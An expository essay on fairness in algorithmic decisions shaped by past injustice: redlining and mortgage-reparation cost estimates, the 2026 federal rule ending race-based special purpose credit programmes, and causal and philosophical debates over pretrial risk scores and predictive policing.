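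Redlining means refusing mortgages or mortgage insurance to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which refinanced mortgages during the Depression, graded neighbourhoods from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous") and coloured the D areas red. For the grades, it relied on local lenders, estate agents and assessors, who treated Black and immigrant residents as a risk. A separate agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), insured lenders against default and refused to insure loans in such neighbourhoods. Congress outlawed redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

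In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) carried out two studies of this history. The first estimates what happened to neighbourhoods that received a D, and the second estimates how much money today's Black applicants would need to get a mortgage on good terms. They argue that a lender's model can be perfectly accurate about an applicant's low savings and still pass on the effects of past housing policy. In 2019 the median net wealth of White Americans was $184,000, compared with $23,000 for Black Americans. A family with little wealth makes a smaller down payment and so looks like a worse risk to a lender.

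### What happened to D-graded neighbourhoods

Many neighbourhoods that received a D were already poor, so a simple comparison with the rest of the city would confuse the causes of the grade with its effects. To avoid this, So and colleagues compared each D-graded neighbourhood with up to 100 better-graded ones within 15 kilometres. For a D-graded part of Boston, these included parts of Cambridge and Brookline.

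So and colleagues then estimated each neighbourhood's propensity score, the probability that it would get a D given its population, density, share of White residents, segregation, median rent and age of buildings, all as of 1940. If two neighbourhoods were equally likely to get a D and only one did, the later difference between them is an estimate of the grade's effect. They matched neighbourhoods with similar scores, separately weighted neighbourhoods according to their scores, and followed three outcomes up to 2016.

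The first was home values, which were lower in D-graded neighbourhoods than in comparable ones throughout the period. The gap levelled off somewhat in the 1970s, widened until the 2000s, narrowed for a while, and then widened sharply after the foreclosure crisis. Since the gap already existed in 1940, only a few years after HOLC drew the maps, part of it was probably a reason for the D grade rather than a result of it.

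The second was home ownership among non-White people. Around the time of the Fair Housing Act, their ownership rate became about 10 percentage points higher in D-graded neighbourhoods than in comparable ones. So and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of continued segregation. The Federal Housing Administration had begun to insure mortgages for Black buyers, but mostly in segregated neighbourhoods, where decades of neglect had left many houses in poor condition, and lenders charged these buyers more. The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls this "predatory inclusion".

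The third was the return from owning a home for ten years. In the 1940s, it was 0.16 lower in D-graded neighbourhoods by the matching method and 0.20 lower by the weighting method. So and colleagues define the return as the rise in the median home value divided by the value at the end of the ten years. A gap of 0.20 could therefore mean that a $100,000 home kept its value while a comparable one rose to $125,000. The gap closed after the Fair Housing Act and then reversed, with some fluctuation, until the 2000s. By 2016 it was about as large as before the Act.

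Homes in D-graded neighbourhoods could earn better returns than homes elsewhere while falling further behind them in value. If a $100,000 home gains 50 per cent and a $200,000 home gains 40 per cent, the cheaper home has the better return, but the price gap grows from $100,000 to $130,000. A family that bought in a D-graded area in 1975 may therefore have done well on its investment but still been unable to afford a house elsewhere.

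### Did the maps cause the refusals?

Some researchers doubt that the HOLC maps led banks to turn people away. HOLC refinanced mortgages for many Black borrowers, while the FHA ran the discriminatory insurance programme. So and colleagues cite Wenfei Xu on this point. Xu compiled much of the data for their first study and has compared HOLC's map of Chicago with the FHA's.

So and colleagues reply that the maps are still good evidence of how officials and the property industry saw each neighbourhood. They cite historical research showing that HOLC and the FHA worked closely together and took their theories of land value from the same academics, many of them influenced by eugenics. This is a reasonable defence of using the maps, but it changes what the study estimates. If a D grade only indicates that lenders already distrusted a place, the results describe the effect of that distrust, not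 what would have happened if HOLC had never drawn a map. Anyone setting a counterfactual target would have to decide whether to remove the maps, the FHA's insurance rules or the whole industry's prejudice, and the three could lead to very different amounts.

The estimates also depend on the six characteristics covering everything relevant, which So and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve with such scarce historical data. Suppose a neighbourhood got a D because it was next to a steelworks. Its homes would probably have gained less value whatever its grade, but the method would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the grade. The estimates could be too small if lenders also avoided neighbourhoods with a C ("Definitely Declining"), because these are in the comparison group and would have been harmed too.

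Even a perfect estimate of the harm to each neighbourhood would not show what each family lost. Immigrants lived in D-graded areas too, and people have moved in and out ever since. The families who lost most may be those who could not buy a home anywhere, and their loss does not appear in house prices.

### The cost of reversing a refusal

In the second study, which does not use the results of the first, So and colleagues trained a model on mortgage applications from 2020, which American lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The data included 3.1 million applications for conventional loans and 826,000 for FHA-insured ones. The model predicts whether an applicant will get a prime loan, meaning one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark for similar loans. Applicants who would get only a more expensive loan count as refused.

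The model is a logistic regression, which adds up an applicant's characteristics, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

score = b₀ + b₁ × (loan-to-value ratio) + b₂ × (debt-to-income ratio) + other terms

The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a share of the property's price, and the debt-to-income ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The other terms include income, loan size and facts about the neighbourhood. So and colleagues left out race and gender, because lenders generally aren't allowed to use them, but included the share of minority residents in the area.

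They then calculated what change would get each refused Black applicant approved. They allowed only the two ratios to change, since a reparations programme can give people money for a down payment or help with their debts, but cannot change their salaries or the price of the house. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $85,000 to buy a $100,000 home. Her score is 0.3 too low for approval, and each percentage point of the loan-to-value ratio lowers it by 0.06. The ratio has to fall by 0.3 ÷ 0.06 = 5 points, from 85 to 80 per cent, which would cost the programme $5,000. If the programme instead had to reduce her debt payments from 45 to 41 per cent of a monthly income of $5,000, it would have to pay $200 a month.

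| | Conventional loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants the model refused a prime loan | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that money could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Refusals that money could not reverse | 2,802 | 7,918 |
| Total help with down payments | $891 million | none |
| Average help with down payments | $41,256 | none |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
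| Average help with debts, per month | $205 | $578 |

Down payments made no difference to FHA-insured loans in the model, a result So and colleagues attribute to the low minimum down payment of 3.5 per cent of the price.

According to So and colleagues, one refused Black applicant for a conventional loan needs $41,256 on average, together with $205 a month. But $891 million divided by the 39,028 reversible cases is only about $22,800. Dividing it by $41,256 gives about 21,600 people, and dividing $3.6 million by $205 gives about 17,600, which add up to roughly the number of reversible cases. Most likely, each applicant received one kind of help or the other, and each average covers only the people who received that kind. Multiplying $41,256 by all 39,028 cases would give a budget of $1.6 billion, almost twice the published total.

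The cost of helping with debts is also harder to estimate than the cost of helping with down payments, because the help may have to continue. So and colleagues give the example of a borrower who owes $40,000 on a car and pays $200 a month. A programme that made the payments for a year would spend $2,400 and leave most of the debt in place. At $26 million a month, help for the FHA applicants would cost $312 million in the first year.

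### Evanston's $25,000

In 2021, Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, approved the first government reparations programme for Black Americans. It offered $25,000 to Black people who had lived in the city between 1919 and the late 1960s, and to their descendants. Recipients could use the money to buy or repair a home or to pay off a mortgage.

So and colleagues tested whether Evanston's $25,000 would be enough, using applicants from all of Cook County, which includes Chicago. The average refused applicant for a conventional loan needed $33,289 for a down payment. Putting $25,000 towards the down payment would have reversed the decision for 500 (27.1 per cent) of the 1,843 Black applicants whom the model refused a conventional loan. For FHA-insured loans, spending the money on debts over two years would have reversed about two-thirds of 2,266 refusals. So and colleagues conclude that Evanston may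 need to offer more for down payments and find a way to reduce people's debts.

The result for FHA-insured loans is less encouraging than it looks. Spread over two years, $25,000 covers about $1,040 of debt payments a month, but a mortgage usually lasts 30 years. Unless the borrower has paid off her other debts by the third year, she will then have to make those payments on top of the mortgage, and the figure the lender used to approve her will no longer be accurate.

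The test also measures only one possible aim of the payments, which is to help recipients get mortgages. A recipient who repairs her roof has benefited even if no bank would lend to her, and in 2023 the city began letting people take the money in cash. If the $25,000 is compensation for what Evanston did to a family, it can serve its purpose without leading to a mortgage.

In May 2024 Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, sued the city in federal court on behalf of descendants of former residents who were not Black. It argued that the programme's racial condition violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

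### How far to trust the figures

The mortgage data do not include credit scores, which matter greatly to lenders. According to So and colleagues, this affects the model's accuracy, but a housing programme could not change people's credit histories anyway. That is true, but the omission also affects the estimated cost. People with poor credit histories probably tend to have smaller down payments too, so the model may attribute refusals to the down payment when they were due to credit history. A bank would then turn down some of the 39,028 applicants even after the programme had paid.

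The model's refusals may also differ from those of actual lenders. According to the summary statistics, about 135,000 of the applicants for conventional loans were Black, so the model refused about 31 per cent of them. Lenders refused or charged subprime rates to only about 8 per cent of conventional applicants of all races. The rate for Black applicants may well have been much higher, but So and colleagues do not report how often the model agreed with the lenders about them. Under the published settings, a lower income also seems to improve an applicant's chances if everything else is equal. This can happen when a model uses overlapping measures, such as income, loan size and debt relative to income, but it is a reason not to assume that the model matches a bank's real rule.

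A more common objection is that helping people to buy homes they can barely afford could cause another foreclosure crisis. So and colleagues mention this criticism and cite a study that attributes foreclosures more to the terms of subprime loans than to the characteristics of borrowers. Their proposal is also safer in this respect than lending to people as if they had savings they lack, because the programme pays the missing money. An owner who borrows 80 per cent of a home's price can sell it after a 10 per cent fall in prices and still repay the loan, which she could not do if she had borrowed 95 per cent. The bank applies its usual standards and does not knowingly take on extra risk. But a larger down payment does not help her keep up the payments if she loses her job.

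Because the figures cover only people who applied for a mortgage, So and colleagues describe their estimate as a minimum. A renter who has never had enough savings to approach a bank may have lost more from redlining than anyone in the data. The Supreme Court faced the same problem with the drivers who never applied for long-distance work. A national programme would also attract new applicants, so its cost would depend partly on how generous it was.

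### Redress, or a just future

The $891 million is not an estimate of what redlining took from anyone. It measures how far today's applicants are from getting a loan. In the savings example, returning the $15,000 that each member of group B lost would cost $75,000. Bringing everyone in the group up to the bank's $40,000 cut-off would cost $60,000, divided very differently:

| Actual savings (group B) | Payment to return the loss | Payment to reach the cut-off |
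|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $15,000 | none |
| $50,000 | $15,000 | none |

The second method gives nothing to two people who lost as much as the others, and gives the poorest person twice what she lost. In the mortgage study, a Black immigrant who arrived in 2015 would qualify for help, while a Black family that lost a great deal to redlining but can now get a loan would not.

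The researcher Aurora Zhang helps to explain this by distinguishing reparation as redress for a past wrong from reparation as building a just future. On the first view, the amount depends on what the wrong took, and people are owed it whether or not they are poor today. On the second, the amount depends on what it would take to make conditions acceptable, and history matters mainly because it explains how present conditions came about.

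The first study by So and colleagues serves redress, while the second mostly serves the aim of equalising outcomes between groups. In the second, they use redlining to justify the programme but not to calculate its size. This is a legitimate choice, but a critic could ask why the programme should be limited to Black applicants, since a poor White applicant may be just as far from getting a loan. An advocate of redress has an answer, but needs an estimate of each family's loss, which the first study cannot provide.

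The two aims also have different end points. Redress ends when the debt is paid. But So and colleagues cite work by Derenoncourt and colleagues on the racial wealth gap from 1860 to 2020, which suggests that even a large one-off payment might not close the gap, because Black and White Americans accumulate wealth at different rates. Ending the gap would therefore require changing how people build wealth, for instance through lasting support for home ownership.

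Some programmes identify a past wrong, then provide the remedy in the form that buyers need now. *Access to Housing and Technology that Repairs*, an interview in which So speaks with Bryan, describes one in Washington State. The state first commissioned research on racially restrictive covenants, deed clauses that barred certain groups from buying or living in a home. The legislature then used the findings to justify a programme that helps with down payments.

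### Choosing borrowers by race or by place

American banks have offered such help mainly through special purpose credit programmes, which lend on easier terms to people who have difficulty getting credit. *How People-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap* (2022) describes programmes that select disadvantaged borrowers directly, for example by race. Other programmes select neighbourhoods, as Bank of America did with a mortgage programme for Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that the bank would identify the neighbourhoods from census data and not require applicants to disclose their race.

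So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, used a predictive model to compare these approaches. They estimated that if programmes open to people on the basis of race were available throughout the country, such programmes would narrow the gap in housing wealth between Black and White Americans two to three times as much as other existing kinds of programme.

A simple calculation shows how a difference of this size could arise. Suppose a bank can fund 100 loans. If it lends only to Black borrowers, they receive all 100. If it instead selects neighbourhoods where 40 per cent of borrowers are Black, they receive 40, so the first programme reaches two and a half times as many Black borrowers for the same money. A place-based programme may even widen the gap if White buyers use it to move into a neighbourhood where prices are about to rise.

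The result therefore depends partly on how success is defined. So and D'Ignazio measure it by the gap between racial groups, and a programme that selects people by race will tend to do best by that measure. If the aim were to help everyone whose family had too little wealth to buy a home, a loan to a poor White family would also count as a success. The comparison also does not show that the money would go to the people redlining harmed. A programme for descendants of people who lived in D-graded neighbourhoods would be closer to redress, but it would include some White families and leave out Black families who suffered elsewhere.

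So told Bryan that explicitly treating people differently is almost the only way to correct the underlying inequality. He also objects to the usual practice of charging riskier borrowers more. Families who have small down payments because of past discrimination are charged higher interest as a result, so the discrimination costs them twice.

### The federal rules in 2026

For-profit lenders can no longer run the kind of programme that did best in So and D'Ignazio's comparison. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned racial discrimination in lending since 1976, with an exception for special purpose credit programmes that meet regulators' standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes how the exception used to work. A bank needed a written plan to help a group of people who, under its usual standards, would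 probably not get credit or would get it on worse terms. It could then require applicants to share a characteristic such as race. The bank did not have to prove that anyone had wronged them, so the exception depended more on present need than on redress.

In February 2022 eight federal agencies issued a statement encouraging lenders to set up these programmes. The Bureau's new rule, published on April 22, 2026 and in effect since July 21, reversed that policy. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that the ban applies to for-profit organisations. A bank can still select borrowers by income, for instance, though the rule adds other conditions. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the rule practically ends for-profit lenders'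 ability to offer any such programmes.

The rule also changes the law on redlining itself by ending liability under the Act for policies that are neutral on their face but put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Regulation B had mentioned that this kind of liability could apply to credit scoring systems. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so that it covers only what lenders say, write or show in images, and no longer their decisions about where to open branches or advertise. The CFPB insists that redlining remains illegal, because lenders still may not refuse anyone credit, or offer worse terms, on grounds of race. But a bank that avoids Black neighbourhoods may receive few applications from their residents in the first place.

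Other agencies followed on August 25, when seven of the eight withdrew the 2022 statement. The Federal Reserve withdrew it separately. According to *7 agencies void targeted loan cover*, a Cobalt Intelligence newsletter for business lenders, the notice ends by stating that federal law does not authorise general remedial "equity" initiatives without specific cases of unlawful discrimination. That position leaves little room for programmes that aim for a more equal future. It resembles the Supreme Court's approach to seniority, in which a remedy depended on what a particular employer had done to particular people.

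Some banks had already ended their programmes by then, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026). But the ICBA, an association of community banks, had objected to the proposed rule, arguing that without race or sex as a criterion, the programmes would do less to increase access to credit in underserved areas. It repeated this objection in *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026).

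The rule now faces at least two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups filed the second against the Bureau on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging all three changes, and point out that the gap in home ownership between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer was writing for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the organisations representing them.

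A victory could restore the old exception under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which separately bans racial discrimination. Orrick's *Agencies jointly rescind 2022 interagency statement on special purpose credit programs* (2026) explains that the statement the agencies withdrew in August had also included assurances about that law. A bank that reopened a programme for Black borrowers would therefore lack those assurances.

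## Crime prediction: when past injustice has changed the real risk

A bank that lends as if a past injustice had not happened bears much of the loss from any defaults itself, but when a court treats defendants this way, the harm falls on the victims of any offences they commit. Suppose that 30 out of 100 defendants from a segregated neighbourhood will commit an offence if the court releases them before trial, and that only 20 would have done so without segregation. The court releases anyone whose risk is below 25 per cent. If it uses the 20 per cent risk that defendants would have posed without segregation, it releases all 100, expecting 20 offences, and 30 occur. The victims of the ten additional offences did not create the segregation, and some of them probably live with its effects too.

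Relying on the actual figure also does harm. The court then detains all 100 defendants, including 70 who would have committed no offence, because of a risk that segregation helped to create.

The difficulty is smaller if the records are wrong, for example because police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour. But where segregation and poverty have raised the actual rate of offending, accurate records reflect a real danger, and a court that disregards them exposes potential victims to it.

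### How race can influence a risk score

Many American courts use risk scores when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. COMPAS, for example, rates defendants from 1 to 10. An invented score, in percentage points, shows how race can influence such ratings:

score = 10 + 2 × (Black) + 5 × (number of prior arrests) + 8 × (heavily policed neighbourhood)

The first and last brackets equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that being Black raises a person's chance of living in a heavily policed neighbourhood by 50 percentage points, and that living there adds one arrest. Suppose also that being Black adds half an arrest on average, wherever the person lives.

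| Route from race to the score | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 points |
| Through arrests | 0.5 × 5 | 2.5 points |
| Through neighbourhood | 0.5 × 8 | 4 points |
| Through neighbourhood, then arrests | 0.5 × 1 × 5 | 2.5 points |

Each row is a path-specific effect, and together they add 11 points to the average Black defendant's score. A designer who objects only to the direct use of race removes 2 of those points, while one who also objects to both routes through arrests removes 7. If the designer rules out every route, the requirement is the same as counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

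To calculate these effects in general, a causal model gives a person two races at once. Variables on the chosen routes respond as if the person were Black, and everything else responds as if the person were White. If Y is the outcome, M the number of prior arrests and E an average, the direct effect is:

E[Y(Black, M(White))] − E[Y(White, M(White))]

The first term describes people who are Black but have the arrest records they would have had if they were White. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, compare this kind of calculation to a nicotine patch, which delivers the nicotine without the smoke. It is much less clear that race can be separated into parts in this way, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating a social category as a separate cause applies here too.

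### The nearest fair world

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive characteristic along routes that people judge impermissible. The judgement depends on the decision. A construction company may reasonably test applicants' strength, even though sex influences the results, but an accounting firm may not. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph and mark the impermissible routes.
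2. Set a lower and an upper bound on the effect along those routes, usually close to no effect.
3. Find the probability distribution that respects the bounds and is closest to the actual one.
4. To predict a new person's outcome, use only the information about them that has the same distribution in both worlds, and average over the rest.

They call the distribution found in the third step a "fair world". They measure its distance from the actual distribution by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical:

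D(p‖p*) = Σ p(x) log[p(x) / p*(x)]

Here p is the actual distribution, p* is the fair one, and the sum covers every combination x of characteristics and outcomes. In practice, a program searches for the model that makes the recorded data most probable while keeping the estimated effect within the bounds.

The fourth step is necessary because new defendants come from the actual world. If the method has changed the distribution of prior convictions, a defendant's own convictions no longer fit the model. The program therefore ignores them and averages over the convictions that similar people would have in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser accept this loss of information because they think using all the information as effectively as possible makes the prediction discriminatory.

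The nearest fair distribution may differ from the one that would have existed without the injustice. Suppose two groups differ only in race, and 30 per cent of White defendants and 40 per cent of Black defendants reoffend. If the groups are the same size, the nearest distribution without a direct effect of race gives everyone a risk of 35 per cent. If 80 per cent of defendants are White, it gives everyone a risk of 32 per cent. But if discrimination raised the Black rate and left the White rate unchanged, everyone's risk without discrimination would have been 30 per cent. The results differ because the method makes the smallest change that satisfies the bounds, regardless of which group's figures the injustice altered.

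### The recidivism experiment and later work

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained. The records covered more than 11,000 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, but the experiment included only Black and White defendants. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. For illustration, Nabi and Shpitser assumed that using prior convictions was fair, even if race had influenced them, so only the direct route was impermissible.

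Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from White to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. For a White defendant with a risk of 40 per cent, this would raise the risk to about 46 per cent. Nabi and Shpitser then required the multiplier to stay between 0.95 and 1.05. This reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas leaving race out altogether reduced it to 64.0 per cent.

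The small loss depended heavily on the assumption about prior convictions. In a second experiment, Nabi and Shpitser predicted who had a high income and removed both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82 to 72 per cent.

They also estimated the direct effect of race on COMPAS's own scores as a multiplier of 2.1, and concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had neither the tool's formula nor all its inputs. Any influence of race through a missing input, such as family history, would have looked like a direct effect.

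Later work showed that much of the lost accuracy could come from the method itself. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, found that the search for the nearest distribution was difficult and could settle on a poor answer, and that the method left the distribution of basic characteristics, such as age, unconstrained. They rewrote the model so that the unfair effect became a single number, which a program could set to zero. They also gave each person in the data an adjustable weight, which let them constrain the basic characteristics. Finally, they trained the model on old and new cases together so that it no longer had to average over information about new people.

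In a simulation, the average squared error was 0.999 without a constraint and 3.497 with the original method. Adjustable weights reduced it to 1.166 while keeping the direct effect of the sensitive characteristic close to zero. Rewriting the model alone helped very little, with an error of 3.377. Because the data were artificial, these figures don't show how much accuracy a court would lose today, but they are a reason to doubt that fairness requires losses as large as the original method's.

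*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) extends the approach from predictions to decisions, with child welfare as an example. Race might affect the authorities' decision to separate a child from their family either directly or through an earlier decision by hotline staff, and both routes are arguably impermissible. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) gives a more general form of the constraint, but choosing which routes to constrain still requires ethical judgement about the particular field.

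As with parents' wealth in the credit example, unrecorded causes such as childhood hardship can make it impossible to separate the direct effect of race from its effect through convictions. Nabi and Shpitser recommend collecting better data, calculating a range of possible effects, or constraining the effect through a larger set of routes, if the data can identify it. The last option works only if that effect is at least as big as the one of interest, and it may not be if some routes raise the risk and others lower it. In recidivism prediction, they would rather admit failure for now than use an improper correction that leaves discrimination in place.

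### The case for lowering Black defendants' scores

Nabi and Shpitser also suggest reversing the constraint for affirmative action, so that a university could require race to have a minimum effect in favour of disadvantaged applicants. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Marilyn Zhang (2022) similarly argues that courts should give Black defendants slightly lower pretrial risk scores than their records would otherwise produce.

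The argument starts from Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, under which a society is equal when its members can deal with each other as moral equals and take full part in a democracy. To do this, they need basic capabilities, including health, safety, education, a choice of occupation and equal standing as citizens. Zhang judges a pretrial tool by how its decisions affect people's access to these capabilities, not by whether it is equally accurate for each group.

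Defendants detained before trial may spend between 5 and 200 days in jail, where they risk violence and illness, and they may lose their jobs. They plead guilty almost three times faster than released defendants, and a conviction makes it harder to find work later. They usually keep the right to vote but often can't get a ballot.

Zhang's other main premise is that detention does more harm in communities where many people are already in jail. Past injustice has made incarceration rates much higher in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-White ones. Each further detention separates more children from their parents and weakens the networks through which people find jobs. Even residents who have never been to jail have more mental illness in neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates. So if a tool wrongly recommended detention for 20 per cent of harmless defendants in each group,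 its errors would still do more damage to Black communities. Detaining Black defendants also reinforces the stereotype that links Black people with crime.

Zhang thinks courts that use pretrial risk scores should be more lenient towards Black defendants, even if the arrest data are unbiased. In Zhang's view, even a court that could predict the future perfectly should release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes. Zhang does not defend risk scores in general, and accepts that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

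The proposed rule is therefore affirmative but has no counterfactual target. The adjustment depends on the harm that detention does now, not on how much segregation raised a defendant's risk. Zhang leaves the size of the adjustment to each jurisdiction.

The obvious objection is that some of the people released will commit crimes. Zhang replies that detention also endangers the public, because people detained for a few days are more likely to reoffend later than similar people who are released. Most pretrial offences are minor. In Washington, D.C., only 1 per cent of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial, but the courts had already judged these defendants safe enough to release. The additional people released under an affirmative rule would have higher scores, and more of them might be violent. If courts released 1,000 more people, 10 would commit violent offences at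 a rate of 1 per cent, and 50 would at a rate of 5 per cent.

Many of the victims may also live in the communities that the rule is meant to help. Zhang accepts that the rule would defeat its purpose if it made people substantially less safe, but considers this unlikely. The premise about concentrated harm weakens this answer. If a detention does more damage in a neighbourhood that has already lost many people to jail, a shooting may also do more damage where there have already been many. Zhang would need to compare the two harms, and the result could differ between drug possession and armed robbery.

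The rule also applies to individuals, while much of the evidence concerns neighbourhoods. It would lower the score of a Black defendant from an area where few people go to jail, but not that of a White defendant from an area where many do. The point about racial stereotypes supports basing the adjustment on race, but the points about families and job networks would support basing it on local incarceration rates. Zhang says the details should depend on each city's rates and that other communities might qualify.

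Zhang leaves the balance between fairness and safety to local democratic decisions, so public attitudes to affirmative bail algorithms could affect whether any court adopts one. Lima and colleagues studied those attitudes.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Zhang's argument concerns what detention will do to a community. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks instead at what has already happened to the person. She argues that a decision-maker compounds an injustice if they take the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for acting, and thereby make the victim worse off. In her view, this is a moral reason against the decision.

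In her main example, a woman is more likely to die in the coming year because her partner has abused her. A life insurer that charges her more for this reason is right about her risk. But it also helps to make the abuse cost her money, on top of making her less safe.

Hellman applies the principle to data that accurately reflect the effects of injustice, as well as to inaccurate data. More accurate data will not help someone whose unjust upbringing really has made them more likely to reoffend.

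Hellman's principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. She considers someone whose partner is violent because of abuse he suffered earlier in life. Leaving would add to the harm he has suffered, but Hellman does not think this is a strong enough reason to stay, given the danger. Similarly, other people's safety may justify detaining a defendant who is dangerous because of past injustice. Hellman accepts that the principle may make a difference only in borderline cases, and it does not determine how many points to take off a score.

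In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. He discusses Hellman's example of a state that is considering releasing prisoners early and finds that those who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. He understands the unease about counting the abuse itself against a prisoner. He then imagines that the state instead uses a personality test that measures violent tendencies, and that one prisoner scores badly because of childhood abuse. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for their situation. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ.

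Eidelson would replace her principle with a concern about the future. When disadvantage follows racial lines, it feeds stereotypes and isolates whole communities, which is a reason to avoid decisions that strengthen the pattern, even if the pattern arose innocently. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also thinks the complaint that COMPAS compounds injustice owes part of its appeal to a different duty, one of proportionality.

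### Would the evidence still be informative?

Eidelson's personality test comes close to a principle that Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti later developed in full in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025). Under this principle, a decision-maker first identifies why a piece of evidence is informative, then asks whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, the decision-maker imagines a similar world without the unjust mechanism and asks whether the evidence would still indicate the same thing.

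Loi and colleagues compare two ways of deciding where to send police. One system predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects. Both systems send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. Loi and colleagues nevertheless find the first system more troubling.

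| Evidence | Why it is informative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A segregated neighbourhood's past crime rate | Redlining and segregation led to poor schools, unemployment and crime | Fails |
| Past thefts at a busy station | Crowds make theft easier | Passes |
| Several break-ins on one block within a few nights | Burglars may soon return | Passes |
| Footage of an assault | The camera recorded the event | Passes |

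Without segregation there would probably be fewer assaults to film in some neighbourhoods, but footage of an assault would prove just as much. The test concerns the connection between the evidence and the crime, not how often the evidence turns up. It also removes an unjust policy from the imagined world instead of changing anyone's race, which avoids the objection to treating race as a cause.

Loi and colleagues argue that Hellman's principle cannot explain the difference between the two systems, because the cameras also lead police to burden communities that have already suffered injustice. Hellman could answer that officers who respond to a filmed assault act because of the assault, not because of segregation or its direct effects. Loi and colleagues' test has the advantage of not depending on how one describes the officers' reasons.

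### Why failing the test restricts punishment but not support

Evidence that fails the test may still be accurate. The neighbourhood's crime rate really is high, and its residents need protection. Loi and colleagues therefore accept that the city can use the figures, but call for more caution in using them to impose burdens such as extra patrols or detention, because residents would then suffer for a risk that an injustice created. If the city uses the figures to decide where to improve street lighting or fund mediation between neighbours, the injustice behind the high crime rate is a further reason to act, because the money helps repair its effects.

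They make the same argument about medicine. Low income may predict that a treatment will fail because poorer patients find it hard to get to follow-up appointments. Refusing to treat these patients makes their situation worse, but a hospital can remove the reason for the prediction by paying for their transport.

Support of this kind requires the actual crime figures. If a city overwrote them with estimates of what crime rates would have been without segregation, it would no longer know where to put the lights, just as a bank that overwrites its records may lose track of which borrowers are at risk.

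Punishment and support are not always easy to tell apart. Loi and colleagues accept that residents may see police officers as helpful neighbours or as an outside force, depending on how the officers behave. A judge also cannot work out from a call for caution what to do with a defendant whose risk is 30 per cent but would have been 20 per cent without past injustice. Support may reduce his risk over time, but the judge has to decide now whether to release him.

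### What could anyone know about that other world?

Loi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a world without structural injustice, but they think reasonable confidence about it is enough. In such a world, witnesses would still see people running from crime scenes, because eyesight and memory don't depend on housing policy, but a postcode would probably be much less useful for predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Hellman similarly thinks a decision-maker should go by the best available evidence, and that the reason against a decision is stronger when injustice is more likely to have caused the correlation it relies on.

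Researchers disagree about how to treat prior convictions, which are central to most risk scores, including COMPAS. Loi and colleagues think the connection between prior convictions and later offending could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination, because it partly reflects biased policing and the continuing pressures of poverty. Eidelson writes that the connection would surely exist even if no injustice had affected who has a criminal record. In their experiment, Nabi and Shpitser treated the route through prior convictions as fair, so they kept a correlation that Loi and colleagues would restrict.

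Past injustice may well explain only part of the predictive value of convictions, and the test has no clear answer for such cases. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with three convictions reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of people with none, and that without past injustice the figures would be 45 and 25 per cent. Convictions would still be informative, which suggests that they pass. But Loi and colleagues say historical crime data fails because its predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and by that standard convictions fail too. A court could instead ask how much of the difference would remain without past injustice, here 20 of the 30 percentage points, but it would then need an estimate rather than a yes or no.

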